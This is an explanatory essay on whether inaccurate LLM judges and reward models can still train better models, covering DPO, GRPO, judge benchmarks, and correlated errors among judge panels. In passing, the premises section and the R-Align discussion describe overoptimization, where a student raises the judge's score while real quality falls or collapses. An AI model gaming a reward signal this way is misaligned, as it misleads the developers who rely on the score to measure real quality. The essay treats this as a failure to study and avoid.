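# Why a weak judge can still be a useful training signal

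## Judges, preference data and the case for a weak judge

A large language model first learns to continue text by training on an enormous collection of documents. Its developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training, until it answers questions in a way people find useful. Most post-training methods need a judge, which is something that can tell a better answer from a worse one. The judge can be a person, another language model instructed to grade, a reward model (a network that outputs a score), a set of software tests, or a rule of thumb such as "prefer the longer answer". The model that learns from the judge's output is the student. It is also called the policy in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trying things and receiving scores. The ground truth is the real quality or correctness of an answer, which the judge is meant to measure but which is unavailable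 for most questions.

Judges are used for both evaluation and training. In evaluation, someone wants to know whether an answer is good or whether one model is better than another, so a wrong verdict is a wrong result. In training, an optimizer uses many thousands of verdicts to make small changes to the student, and the overall direction of those changes matters more than any single verdict. A judge could therefore be poor at evaluation and still be good enough for training.

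In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a tiny model, with half a billion parameters, on 30% of a dataset of human verdicts to predict which of two answers people prefer. It matched the human verdict on 63.2% of the remaining pairs. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter student on the tiny model's verdicts on those pairs, giving more weight to the confident ones. A separate reward model scored the student's answers above those of the same model before this training 80.6% of the time, compared with 78.8% when the student learned from human verdicts on the same pairs. These are single runs, and the reward model is itself a judge, so the safe reading is that the tiny model's labels were about as good as human ones. An older method in the same comparison reached 81.4% with a labeller that matched people on only 52.6%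 of pairs, which is close enough to chance to raise the question of how much of the gain came from the labels.

### From verdicts to training

Preference data is made up of preference pairs, each a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to collect them. The student, or an earlier version of it, writes two answers to the same prompt, and a labeller says which is better. Labellers often answer on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", but training commonly ignores the strength of the preference and uses only which answer won.

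Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer only has to be better than the rejected one, so a model can still learn from a pair in which both are wrong. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs at least a dollar, and sometimes more than ten, while a verdict from a strong language model costs less than a cent. This price difference is a large part of why people want cheap judges to work.

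A reward model turns such pairs into a scorer for single answers. The usual recipe takes a language model and adds a last layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. Training fits these numbers to the pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

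Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding a hundred points to the score of every answer to a prompt would leave these probabilities the same.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the student on the pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from the standard goal in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to earn a high reward without drifting far from a fixed reference model, usually the student as it was at the start. For that goal the best possible policy $\pi$ has a known form, and turning the formula around expresses the reward through the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, plus a term that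 depends on the prompt alone. The extra term is very expensive to compute. But it is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference, and what remains is a loss that needs only the student, the reference and the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

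Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs, $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the student gives answer $y$. $g(y)$ is positive when the student gives an answer more often than the reference does, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the student near the reference. Each training step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The step is larger when the student ranks the rejected answer above the chosen one. At the start, the student and reference are identical, so every pair gets the same weight and a wrong label has as large an effect as a right one, in the opposite direction.

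Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works with scores that the judge gives while training runs. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced it, the student writes 64 answers to each question and a reward model scores them all. Each answer $i$ then receives an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's score, $\bar r$ is the average score in its group and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose three answers score 1, 2 and 3. Their advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and a judge who gives 101, 102 and 103 produces exactly the same update. With scores of 1, 2 and 10, however, the advantages become −0.83, −0.58 and 1.41. The order has not changed, yet the middle answer now becomes less likely. GRPO is indifferent to how generous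 a judge is, though not to how the judge spaces its scores.

### How often judges are right

Pairwise accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which the judge prefers the truly better answer, so guessing gives 50%. Measuring it is fairly direct when somebody can check the answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a test in which most items have one good answer among four, so guessing gives 25%. The best judge in the paper's ranking averaged 84.1% over six subject areas, but scored only 66.3% on judging whether an answer obeyed a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter u.

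Nobody can check most open-ended work, so researchers fall back on agreement with people, but people often disagree with each other. Recent measurements of agreement cover answers from AI agents that handle private information (*PrivacyAlign*, 2026); long research reports, which Lv, Zhou and colleagues gave to experts (*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, 2026); the persuasiveness of arguments (*STATe-of-Thoughts*, 2026); dementia-care dialogues (*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, 2026); research plans (*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, 2025); and research ideas (*Distill, Debate, Discover*, 2026).

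| Material | Person with person | Judge with people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-sensitive agent answers | 78.1% | – | *PrivacyAlign* |
| Long research reports | 71.4% | 65.7% | Lv and colleagues |
| Persuasive arguments | 56.0% | 72.0% (majority vote) | *STATe-of-Thoughts* |
| Dementia-care dialogues | – | 81.3% (majority vote) | *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* |
| Research plans | – | 75.3% (majority vote) | *Training AI Co-Scientists* |
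| Research ideas, ties counted | 44.0% | 63.7% and 65.0% (two judges) | *Distill, Debate, Discover* |

In two rows the judge agrees with people more than people agree with each other. This is less surprising for the persuasive arguments, because the judge is compared with a majority vote, in which individual quirks partly cancel out. For the research ideas, ties explain much of the difference, since two people, or a person and a judge, had opposite preferences in only about a tenth of comparisons. Agreement rates generally depend heavily on how ties are counted. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 figure for human agreement of about 63% with ties and 81% without.

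People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days and picked the same side in 68.0% of 75 cases. When their first preference was slight, they did so in 17 of 29 cases. Agreement between annotators also varies widely by dataset. It is commonly measured with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports 0.890 for its own 40,476 pairs, while *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 0.268 for MultiPref. A judge that agrees with humans 65% of the time can therefore be close to the ceiling on one task and mediocre on another.

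A weak judge's mistakes would matter less if they fell mostly on pairs of nearly equal answers, where picking the worse one does little harm. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) has some evidence of this. The judge agreed with the human winner in 11 of 22 cases when its two scores were within two points of each other, in 9 of 10 when they were two to four points apart, and in all 29 when the gap was larger. The samples are small, and the gap between the judge's scores shows its confidence, which is only a proxy for the difference in quality between the answers. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found no such pattern between groups of people. Experts and crowdworkers disagreed on about half of the MultiPref items, both when the two models that wrote the answers were close in quality and when they were far apart. But a strong model can write a bad answer, so the gap between two models is a loose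 guide to the gap between any two of their answers.

The research reports in the table are a second example of the gap between a judge's two jobs. Lv and colleagues used a language model to score each report against a list of criteria written for the report's question. This judge preferred the experts' choice only 65.7% of the time. Using its scores as the reward in GRPO still produced substantial gains on a public benchmark for research reports, although language models also grade that benchmark.

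### The argument for a weak judge

Take a judge with 65% pairwise accuracy and a hundred pairs. Sixty-five labels push the student towards the better answer and thirty-five push it away. If the pushes are of similar size and the wrong ones point in no common direction, a surplus of thirty remains. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. On the data used, the judge prefers the better answer more often than not. If this fails, the labels point backwards and training makes the student worse.
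2. The judge's errors do not line up along a feature the student can learn. If they do, say because the judge likes long answers, the student learns to write long answers.
3. There is enough data for the errors to cancel. With too little, the student learns the accidents of a small sample.
4. Training needs only the order of answers, not their absolute quality. Where a task does need an absolute standard, the student learns to prefer the less bad of two unacceptable answers and nothing tells it that both are unacceptable.
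5. The judge stays better than chance on the answers the student comes to produce. If it does not, the judge's score goes on rising while real quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimization.

Conclusion: the average update improves the student.

The conclusion concerns only the direction of an average step. It doesn't establish how large the improvement is, when it stops, or whether the student ends up better than the judge. It also assumes, as all training does, that what the student learns from one prompt carries over to others.

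The agreement figures above support the first premise on average, but the judge may still be wrong about most questions of a particular kind.

The second premise looks like the weakest of the five. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while labels from language models have low noise and high bias. On that view, a language model judge's errors are more dangerous because it makes the same mistake each time. But not all of a judge's errors are dangerous in this way. Jha's three judges reversed their verdict on between 23.7% and 44.6% of items when the two answers swapped places, which is terrible for evaluation. If the order is random, however, this error affects good and bad answers equally, so the student learns nothing from it.

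Shared errors are more worrying. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different leading companies tend to make mistakes on the same pairs, with a mean error correlation of 0.42. It estimated that a panel of six such judges provided about as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones. Part of the overlap may come from wrong reference labels or pairs that are hard for every judge, so it does not prove that the judges share preferences a student could copy. Still, adding more judges of the same kind provides less evidence than it seems to.

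Human labels may be more biased than the rule of thumb implies. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent annotators from a dataset of harm ratings. Mean ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, and the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Noise scattered evenly around people's real views would have left the mean roughly unchanged. However, harm ratings are unusually contested, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably rest on stable preferences.

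The third premise depends on the second, since more data cannot cancel an error that recurs in all of it. The fourth follows almost directly from the formulas, because DPO uses only which answer won and GRPO uses scores only relative to their group, subject to the reservation about spacing. The fifth is different because it can be true on the first day of training and false a week later. In 2024, *DeepSeekMath* anticipated that an old reward model would become inadequate as the student changed, so it also tried a version of GRPO that keeps retraining the reward model on the student's newest answers, mixed with 10% of older data.

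## How well a judge's accuracy predicts the model it trains

Training a student to test its judge takes days of expensive computing, so developers would rather test the judge on a benchmark. A benchmark for judges is a fixed set of prompts and answers already ranked by quality, and the judge's score is the share it gets right. This score predicts how well a judge selects answers, but it predicts the quality of the trained student much less reliably, so the difference between evaluation and training matters in practice. Sometimes a higher-scoring judge trains a worse student.

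### Selecting answers and training on them

The clearest measurements come from RewardBench 2, where the best judge averaged 84.1%. Malik and colleagues assembled 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, mathematics, safety, precise instructions, staying on topic, and "ties", questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. About 70% of the prompts are unreleased questions from real users, so judges are unlikely to have been trained on them. The reference verdicts come from software checks, agreement between language models, or manual checking, depending on the domain.

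They then compared these scores with the judges' performance in best-of-N selection, where a model writes N answers and the judge picks the one it scores highest, without changing the model. Across 113 reward models, each choosing among 16 answers, the benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers had a Pearson correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. This correlation is strong but slightly unsurprising, because the benchmark tests picking the best of four answers, which is much the same task as picking the best of 16.

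Seventeen reward models each trained the same student, an open 8-billion-parameter model called Tulu 3 8B SFT. The training method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO that also makes high-scoring answers more likely but uses a second network to estimate the expected score. Each run took two days on 16 graphics processors. The student averaged 54.1 over nine tests of ability before training, and a version trained with DPO on similar preference data averages 60.3.

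| Judges | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Student after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the student's own lineage, with matching prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three that learned from flipped labels | 42.0, 21.9, 6.1 | 49.8, 39.7, 20.8 | 56.4, 54.2, 38.0 |
| Two from the student's lineage, with different prompts | 65.6, 66.7 | 49.2, 50.0 | 58.5, 57.0 |
| Three that started from a different model | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

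Accuracy matters a great deal among the least accurate judges. Guessing would score about 25%. The judge that scored 6.1% lowered the student's score by 16 points, while the one that scored 21.9% left it unchanged. The first premise of the argument for weak judges predicts this pattern.

Above a score of about 50, however, better judges stopped producing better students. The nine judges in the first row differ by 19 points on the benchmark, yet their students finished within 1.2 points of each other, and the best student learned from a judge that scored only 55.6. The three highest-scoring judges were also the best at selecting answers, but they improved the student by two points at most. Over all 17 runs, the published figures give a correlation of 0.72 between the judge's benchmark score and the student's final result. Three of the judges were trained on flipped labels, and nobody would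 choose to use them in practice. Without those three, the correlation is −0.72.

Malik and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between judge and student. They argue that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the student and learn from similar prompts. The three top scorers started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares an ancestor with the student but went through different post-training. The researchers still saw the gap when they loosened the penalty that keeps the student near its starting point, and scores on other judge benchmarks showed the same pattern. They also found that reward models slightly favor answers from their own base model, which could be part of the cause, although the experiments don't establish that. They advise applying a high-scoring judge's training recipe to one's own model instead of downloading the judge.

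The evidence for the lineage explanation is still weak because it comes from only three judges and one student. The flat stretch may also be partly due to a limit on how much this student could gain from this kind of data, about six points, whichever judge was used. Each result comes from the best checkpoint of its run, so a student that peaked early and then got worse can look as good as one that kept improving.

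Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *ActiveUltraFeedback* when choosing a judge to label preference pairs. The top reward model in the RewardBench 2 ranking, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, scored 83.9% in their test. Qwen3-235B, a general language model that they prompted to grade answers, scored 74.4%. Yet in early experiments the Skywork labels caused "significant degradation" of the models they fine-tuned, so they used Qwen. They give no figures for the drop, so the result is only suggestive. Lineage is unlikely to explain it, because their main experiments used the same Tulu student, which descends from Llama, as does the Skywork judge, while Qwen belongs to a different family.

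*R-Align* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison of two judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had comparable accuracy on three benchmarks, and each then supplied the reward for training a Qwen3-8B student under the same set-up. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The student trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed across general knowledge, science, coding and instruction following. This time the better judge came from the student's own model family, so the result is consistent with the lineage explanation but doesn't rule out others.

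### Less accurate verdicts, better students

Two different judges differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference mattered. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, instead kept the judge fixed and changed how it reports its verdicts. Their questions come from medicine and science and have no single right answer, so each has a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. One criterion might be that the answer mentions the stomach trouble that iron supplements can cause. The judge checks the criteria one at a time, and the reward is

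$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, negative if the criterion describes a fault, and $z_k$ is the judge's verdict. In the true/false format $z_k$ is 1 or 0. In the rating format the judge gives a score from 0 to 10, which allows partial credit.

The experiment used GRPO to train two students, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, under either a 3-billion-parameter judge or the larger GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-120B then graded the trained students on four test sets, giving 16 comparisons between the two judging formats. Ratings produced the better student in 10 of them, which is weak evidence on its own because a fair coin gives ten or more heads in 16 tosses about 23% of the time. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings produced the better student in seven of eight comparisons, even though they lowered the judge's accuracy in all four combinations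 of student and subject. With the small judge, ratings raised accuracy in three of four combinations but produced the better student in only three of eight comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues think ratings work better because they break ties. Their reward tie rate is the share of answer pairs within a group that receive exactly the same reward, averaged over all groups. Suppose a judge gives six answers a reward of 0.8, a seventh 0.6 and an eighth 0. Eight answers form 28 pairs, and 15 are tied, so the tie rate for this group is 53.6%. GRPO turns these rewards into an advantage of about 0.47 for each of the six top answers, −0.28 for the seventh and −2.56 for the last. Training therefore moves the student away from the worst answer but doesn't teach it which of the top six is best. If all eight rewards were equal, every advantage would be zero and the student would learn nothing from the group.

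Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of student, judge and subject. But a low tie rate can't be enough to make a judge useful for training, since a judge that picked scores at random from a fine scale would also have few ties. Two other experiments help separate the possibilities. In one, the judge gave its verdict before its written critique instead of after. In the other, it assessed all the criteria in a single call.

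| Change from the default | Judge's accuracy | Tie rate | Student better in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, GPT-OSS-20B judge | Fell in 4 of 4 | Fell in 4 of 4 | 7 of 8 |
| Ratings, small judge | Rose in 3 of 4 | Fell in 4 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| Verdict before critique, both judges | Highest of three orders in 5 of 8 | Rose in 6 of 8 | 12 of 16 |
| All criteria in one call, both judges | Fell in 7 of 8 | Rose in 7 of 8 | 6 of 16 |

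Neither column reliably predicts the last one. Putting the verdict first produced better students despite more ties, and with the small judge it did so in all eight comparisons. Grading everything at once made the judge less accurate, made ties more common and usually made the student worse, as one would expect. In these experiments, a judge's accuracy and its usefulness for training sometimes moved in opposite directions.

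The size of the effect is also in doubt. The gain exceeded the larger of the two run-to-run standard deviations in only three of the seven wins with GPT-OSS-20B. The largest gain was from 0.557 to 0.589. Each trained student was also scored on two of the tests, so the eight comparisons are not independent. When the team repeated the comparison with a student and judge of 7 billion parameters each, ratings won three of four.

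The claim that accuracy fell also needs some care, because some of the fall may come from defining accuracy differently for the two formats. A true/false verdict is right if it matches the majority of the three language models that supplied the reference labels. A rating earns partial credit according to its distance from the three models' average rating, so a judge that gives 7 where the average is 10 loses 0.3 of a point, although a verdict of "true" on the same criterion could have counted as fully correct. A lesser concern is that one of the three models also graded the finished students.

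### The first reports

Researchers began to report in 2024 that a more accurate judge does not always train a better model. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small T5 language models to answer ambiguous factual questions. Their judges were reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, which they stopped training at different points so that accuracy ranged from 44% to 77%. Moderately accurate judges produced better language models than the most accurate judges did. Chen, Zhu and colleagues suggested that highly accurate judges led to overfitting, and that moderately accurate ones often gave more varied rewards, which let the language model explore more.

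The result drew attention to the question but is not strong evidence for a paradox. The reward models that graded the finished students were only 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the best judges in the experiment. Also, even if accuracy made no difference, the best student among many runs would usually come from a judge other than the most accurate one, because only one judge can be the most accurate. The experiment may therefore show only that accuracy mattered little over this range, not that too much of it does harm.

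Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a way around the missing ground truth. They trained ten reward models on the same data after flipping a different share of the labels for each, and then let each model in turn play the part of the truth while the other nine acted as imperfect judges. This gave 90 combinations in which they could measure both the judge's accuracy and the student's true quality exactly. To measure the result of training, they compared the student's gain under the imperfect judge with its gain under the true one:

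$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{judge}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{true}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

$J$ is the average true reward and $\pi_0$ is the student before training. If training on the truth raises the average from 2 to 6 and training on the judge raises it from 2 to 5, the ratio is 0.75.

The Spearman rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO. More accurate judges tended to produce better students, but judges with nearly equal accuracy could produce quite different ones. The setting favored accuracy as a predictor, since all the judges came from the same base model as the student and differed mainly in how many random label errors they had learned from. Judges with different base models and training data can err in more ways.

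Wen and colleagues also worked out what the relationship would be if a judge's errors were pure noise. Suppose the judge's score equals true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow normal distributions. Pairwise accuracy $a$ then determines the share $s$ of any gain in the judge's score that reflects a real improvement. They solved the equations numerically, but the answer has a simple form:

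$$s = \sin^2\!\big(\pi\,(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

A judge with 65% accuracy gives $s \approx 0.21$, one with 75% gives 0.50, and one with 90% gives 0.90. Under these idealized assumptions, selecting answers by the 65% judge's scores still improves quality, although about four-fifths of the apparent improvement is not real. A developer would also learn nearly everything worth knowing about the judge from its accuracy.

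Not all the measured results lay on this curve. When one reward model was treated as the truth, true quality hardly fell as selection became more aggressive, but with another it fell under nearly every judge, including judges of similar accuracy. Random noise can't explain that difference, so some of the errors must have been systematic.

### Where accuracy does predict the outcome

In some settings, more accurate judges do tend to train better models. *RoboReward* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between a learned judge's accuracy and the performance of robots trained on its scores in simulation. Accuracy here means how close the judge's scores are to the correct ones on recordings it did not see in training, which is a stricter standard than ranking pairs correctly. The tasks are narrow, so a judge that does well on the test recordings probably scores similar behavior when the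 robot is trained.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether judges can predict individual users' preferences. It reports that its scores correlate significantly better than those of other benchmarks with the results of both best-of-N selection and PPO. If so, some of the gap between accuracy and training results comes from benchmarks that don't closely resemble the intended use, rather than from accuracy itself.

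Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for successful training. In their results, though, the necessary score seems quite low. Training with the judge that scored 42.0 produced more than a third of the improvement that the good judges produced, and training with the one that scored 49.8 produced all of it. On this evidence, a developer should reject judges that score near or below chance, but should hesitate to pursue extra benchmark points above the middle of the range.

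### What a fixed test set leaves out

A benchmark score measures a judge's accuracy on one set of prompts, but the student may train on quite different ones. When Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite some of their test prompts, the correlation between accuracy and PPO results weakened steadily as the rewritten share grew. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 was negatively correlated with the outcome of training, and that accuracy on prompts from the training set predicted it far better. To compare judges for a particular run, a developer can label a sample of that run's prompts and measure each judge's accuracy on it.

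The choice of test answers also affects how well a judge's accuracy predicts the model it trains. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, using answers written by the student's own model raised the correlation for PPO only from 0.61 to 0.65, and lowered it for best-of-N selection from 0.75 to 0.64. The quality of the answers made more difference. The most informative pairs set a middling answer against a poor one for best-of-N selection, and a very good answer against a middling one for PPO, probably because PPO changes the student more and soon has it writing answers near the top of the range. A judge can score well on the test by spotting bad answers that the student has already stopped giving.

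Accuracy measures only how often a judge ranks answers in the right order. It doesn't measure how far apart the judge's scores are, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues that this spread affects how well the trained model learns. A mistake between two nearly equal answers also counts the same as approving a terrible one, a problem that harm-aware versions of accuracy are meant to correct. And a judge that errs at random has the same accuracy as one that errs just as often but always in favor of the longer answer.

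Finally, the judge is tested once, usually before training starts, on answers that other models wrote. The test may include few or none of the answers that the judge overrates and that training will make more common. The two judges in *R-Align* had similar scores on three benchmarks, and reward rose in both runs even though one of the students was collapsing.

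## Averaging many unreliable verdicts

A judge's random errors cancel out over many verdicts. Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers 60% of the time, and each verdict is right or wrong independently of the rest. A majority of three verdicts is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), which adds up to 64.8%. For any odd number $n$ of verdicts, each right with probability $p$, the binomial distribution gives

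$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With $p = 0.6$, a majority of 25 verdicts is right about 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

The majority verdict becomes more reliable as verdicts are added because the expected lead of right verdicts over wrong ones, $n(2p-1)$, grows faster than its standard deviation, $2\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. If each verdict is right with probability $p = 0.6$, 25 verdicts give an expected lead of 5 and a standard deviation of 4.9, so random variation quite often reverses the result. With 101 verdicts, the expected lead is 20.2 and the standard deviation is 9.8.

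The Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes more accurate as voters are added, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If each is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. For example, when 25 independent voters are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 15% of the time.

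### Repeated verdicts, panels and fresh pairs

"Averaging" can mean asking one judge about the same pair several times, asking several judges about that pair, or asking once about each of many pairs. Training relies mainly on the third kind, and each kind works under different conditions.

Asking a judge the same question again removes only the errors that change from one call to the next. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, describe an extreme case where labels are always right on some items and always wrong on the others, so a majority vote improves nothing. Repetition can even lower accuracy. A judge that is right 90% of the time on half the pairs and 30% of the time on the other half has an overall accuracy of 60%. A majority vote over 25 calls is almost always right on the first half and almost always wrong on the second, so accuracy falls to about 51%.

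Zhang and colleagues measured repeatability separately from accuracy by having their judges assess the same answer against the same criterion five times. Ratings were more repeatable than true/false verdicts in seven of eight settings. Asking a judge the same question again helps less when its answers are more repeatable.

A panel of judges can be more accurate than its best member if the judges make different mistakes and are of similar quality. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give a formula for the accuracy of a majority vote among three labellers of unequal accuracy whose errors are independent. If the labellers are right 65%, 70% and 75% of the time, their majority is right 78.5% of the time, which beats all three. If they are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, the majority is right 78.8% of the time, which is worse than the best labeller alone.

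Fresh pairs work differently because nobody corrects the individual labels. Suppose a judge labels a thousand pairs in which one answer cites a real source and the other an invented one, and it prefers the real source 60% of the time. About 400 labels are wrong and stay wrong. Yet if the errors are independent, the chance that most labels favour the invented source is less than one in a billion, and the average update pushes the student towards real sources. This works even if the judge would make the same 400 mistakes every time, as long as those 400 pairs have nothing else in common that the student could learn instead.

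In real data, answers differ in many ways at once, and only some of the pairs are relevant to any one lesson, so the useful sample for that lesson is smaller than the dataset.

### Ranking models and grading answers

The same cancellation explains how a judge can be poor on single answers and still tell which of two models is better. Take a set of yes-or-no questions, and use the judge's own answers as the answer key, each right with probability $q$. A model with true accuracy $a$ matches the key when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

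$$qa + (1-q)(1-a) = (1-q) + (2q-1)\,a$$

Dorner and Hardt show that if two models' true accuracies differ by $\varepsilon$, their measured accuracies differ by $(2q-1)\varepsilon$ on average. If the judge is right 60% of the time ($q = 0.6$), models that are 80% and 85% accurate will score 56% and 57% on average. Both scores are far too low, but the better model still ranks first. Detecting such a small gap requires a much larger test. If all the errors are independent, it takes about 7,800 questions to pick the better model 95% of the time, compared with about 310 when the answer key is perfect.

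Averaging only works if the judge's errors don't favor either model. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the ranking can reverse completely when the models are better than the judge. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and two models are right on all of those plus some of the rest, for true accuracies of 85% and 90%. Where the judge is wrong, it marks correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct. The 85% model therefore scores 95%, and the 90% model scores 90%.

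Real models overlap less neatly. In the paper's test, Llama 3 70B judged the ten best models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which it was 79% accurate itself. The resulting ranking was heavily scrambled but not reversed. The paper also shows that an agreement rate alone guarantees very little, because a judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time for every model can, in the worst case, misorder models up to 30 points apart. That worst case is unlikely, but a judge's errors may well vary by model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that language model judges favor models similar to themselves.

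### How far judges repeat one another's errors

Suppose each verdict has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average of $n$ verdicts combines $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances:

$$\text{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

More verdicts shrink the second term but leave the first untouched. Independent verdicts would give $\sigma^2/n$, so $n$ correlated ones are worth

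$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, and this can never exceed $1/\rho$. At $\rho = 0.2$, 25 verdicts are worth 4.3 independent ones, 101 are worth 4.8, and no number is worth more than five. A majority of five independent judges with 60% accuracy is right about 68% of the time, so a correlated panel of such judges would level off roughly there instead of approaching certainty.

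Measured correlations between language models are higher than 0.2. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on three sets of questions about language, such as whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each of these questions, and their majority answer served as the truth. The fourth test set was RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, made up of preference pairs. The "if independent" column gives the panel's estimated accuracy if each judge kept its own error rates but erred independently of the others.

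| Test | Best single judge | Majority of nine | If independent | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.5 |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 2.0 |

On MNLI, the mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. The comparison with the best single judge is a little unfair, since nobody can identify that judge without the true answers. Ambiguous questions explain some of the overlap in errors, but probably not most of it, because on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

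The obvious remedies did little. After rewording the prompt or raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, the panel was still equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced that to 1.9. Standard methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and one whose judges make independent errors. Errors were only slightly more correlated between judges from the same model family than between judges from different families, so mixing families gives little protection against shared errors.

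Larger panels have the same problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models were worth between 2.0 and 2.2 votes on the same three language tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, which suggests that replacing weak judges with strong ones won't make a panel more independent. People seem to do better, as Kohli estimates that ten of them would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three language tests.

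In *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on automatic labelling for e-commerce, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but together they still beat each combination alone. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, a larger difference than Kohli found, so a new family added more than a new prompt. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points by replacing at most two members with less accurate but less redundant ones. They chose and scored the panels on the same questions, however, so the gain on new questions may be smaller.

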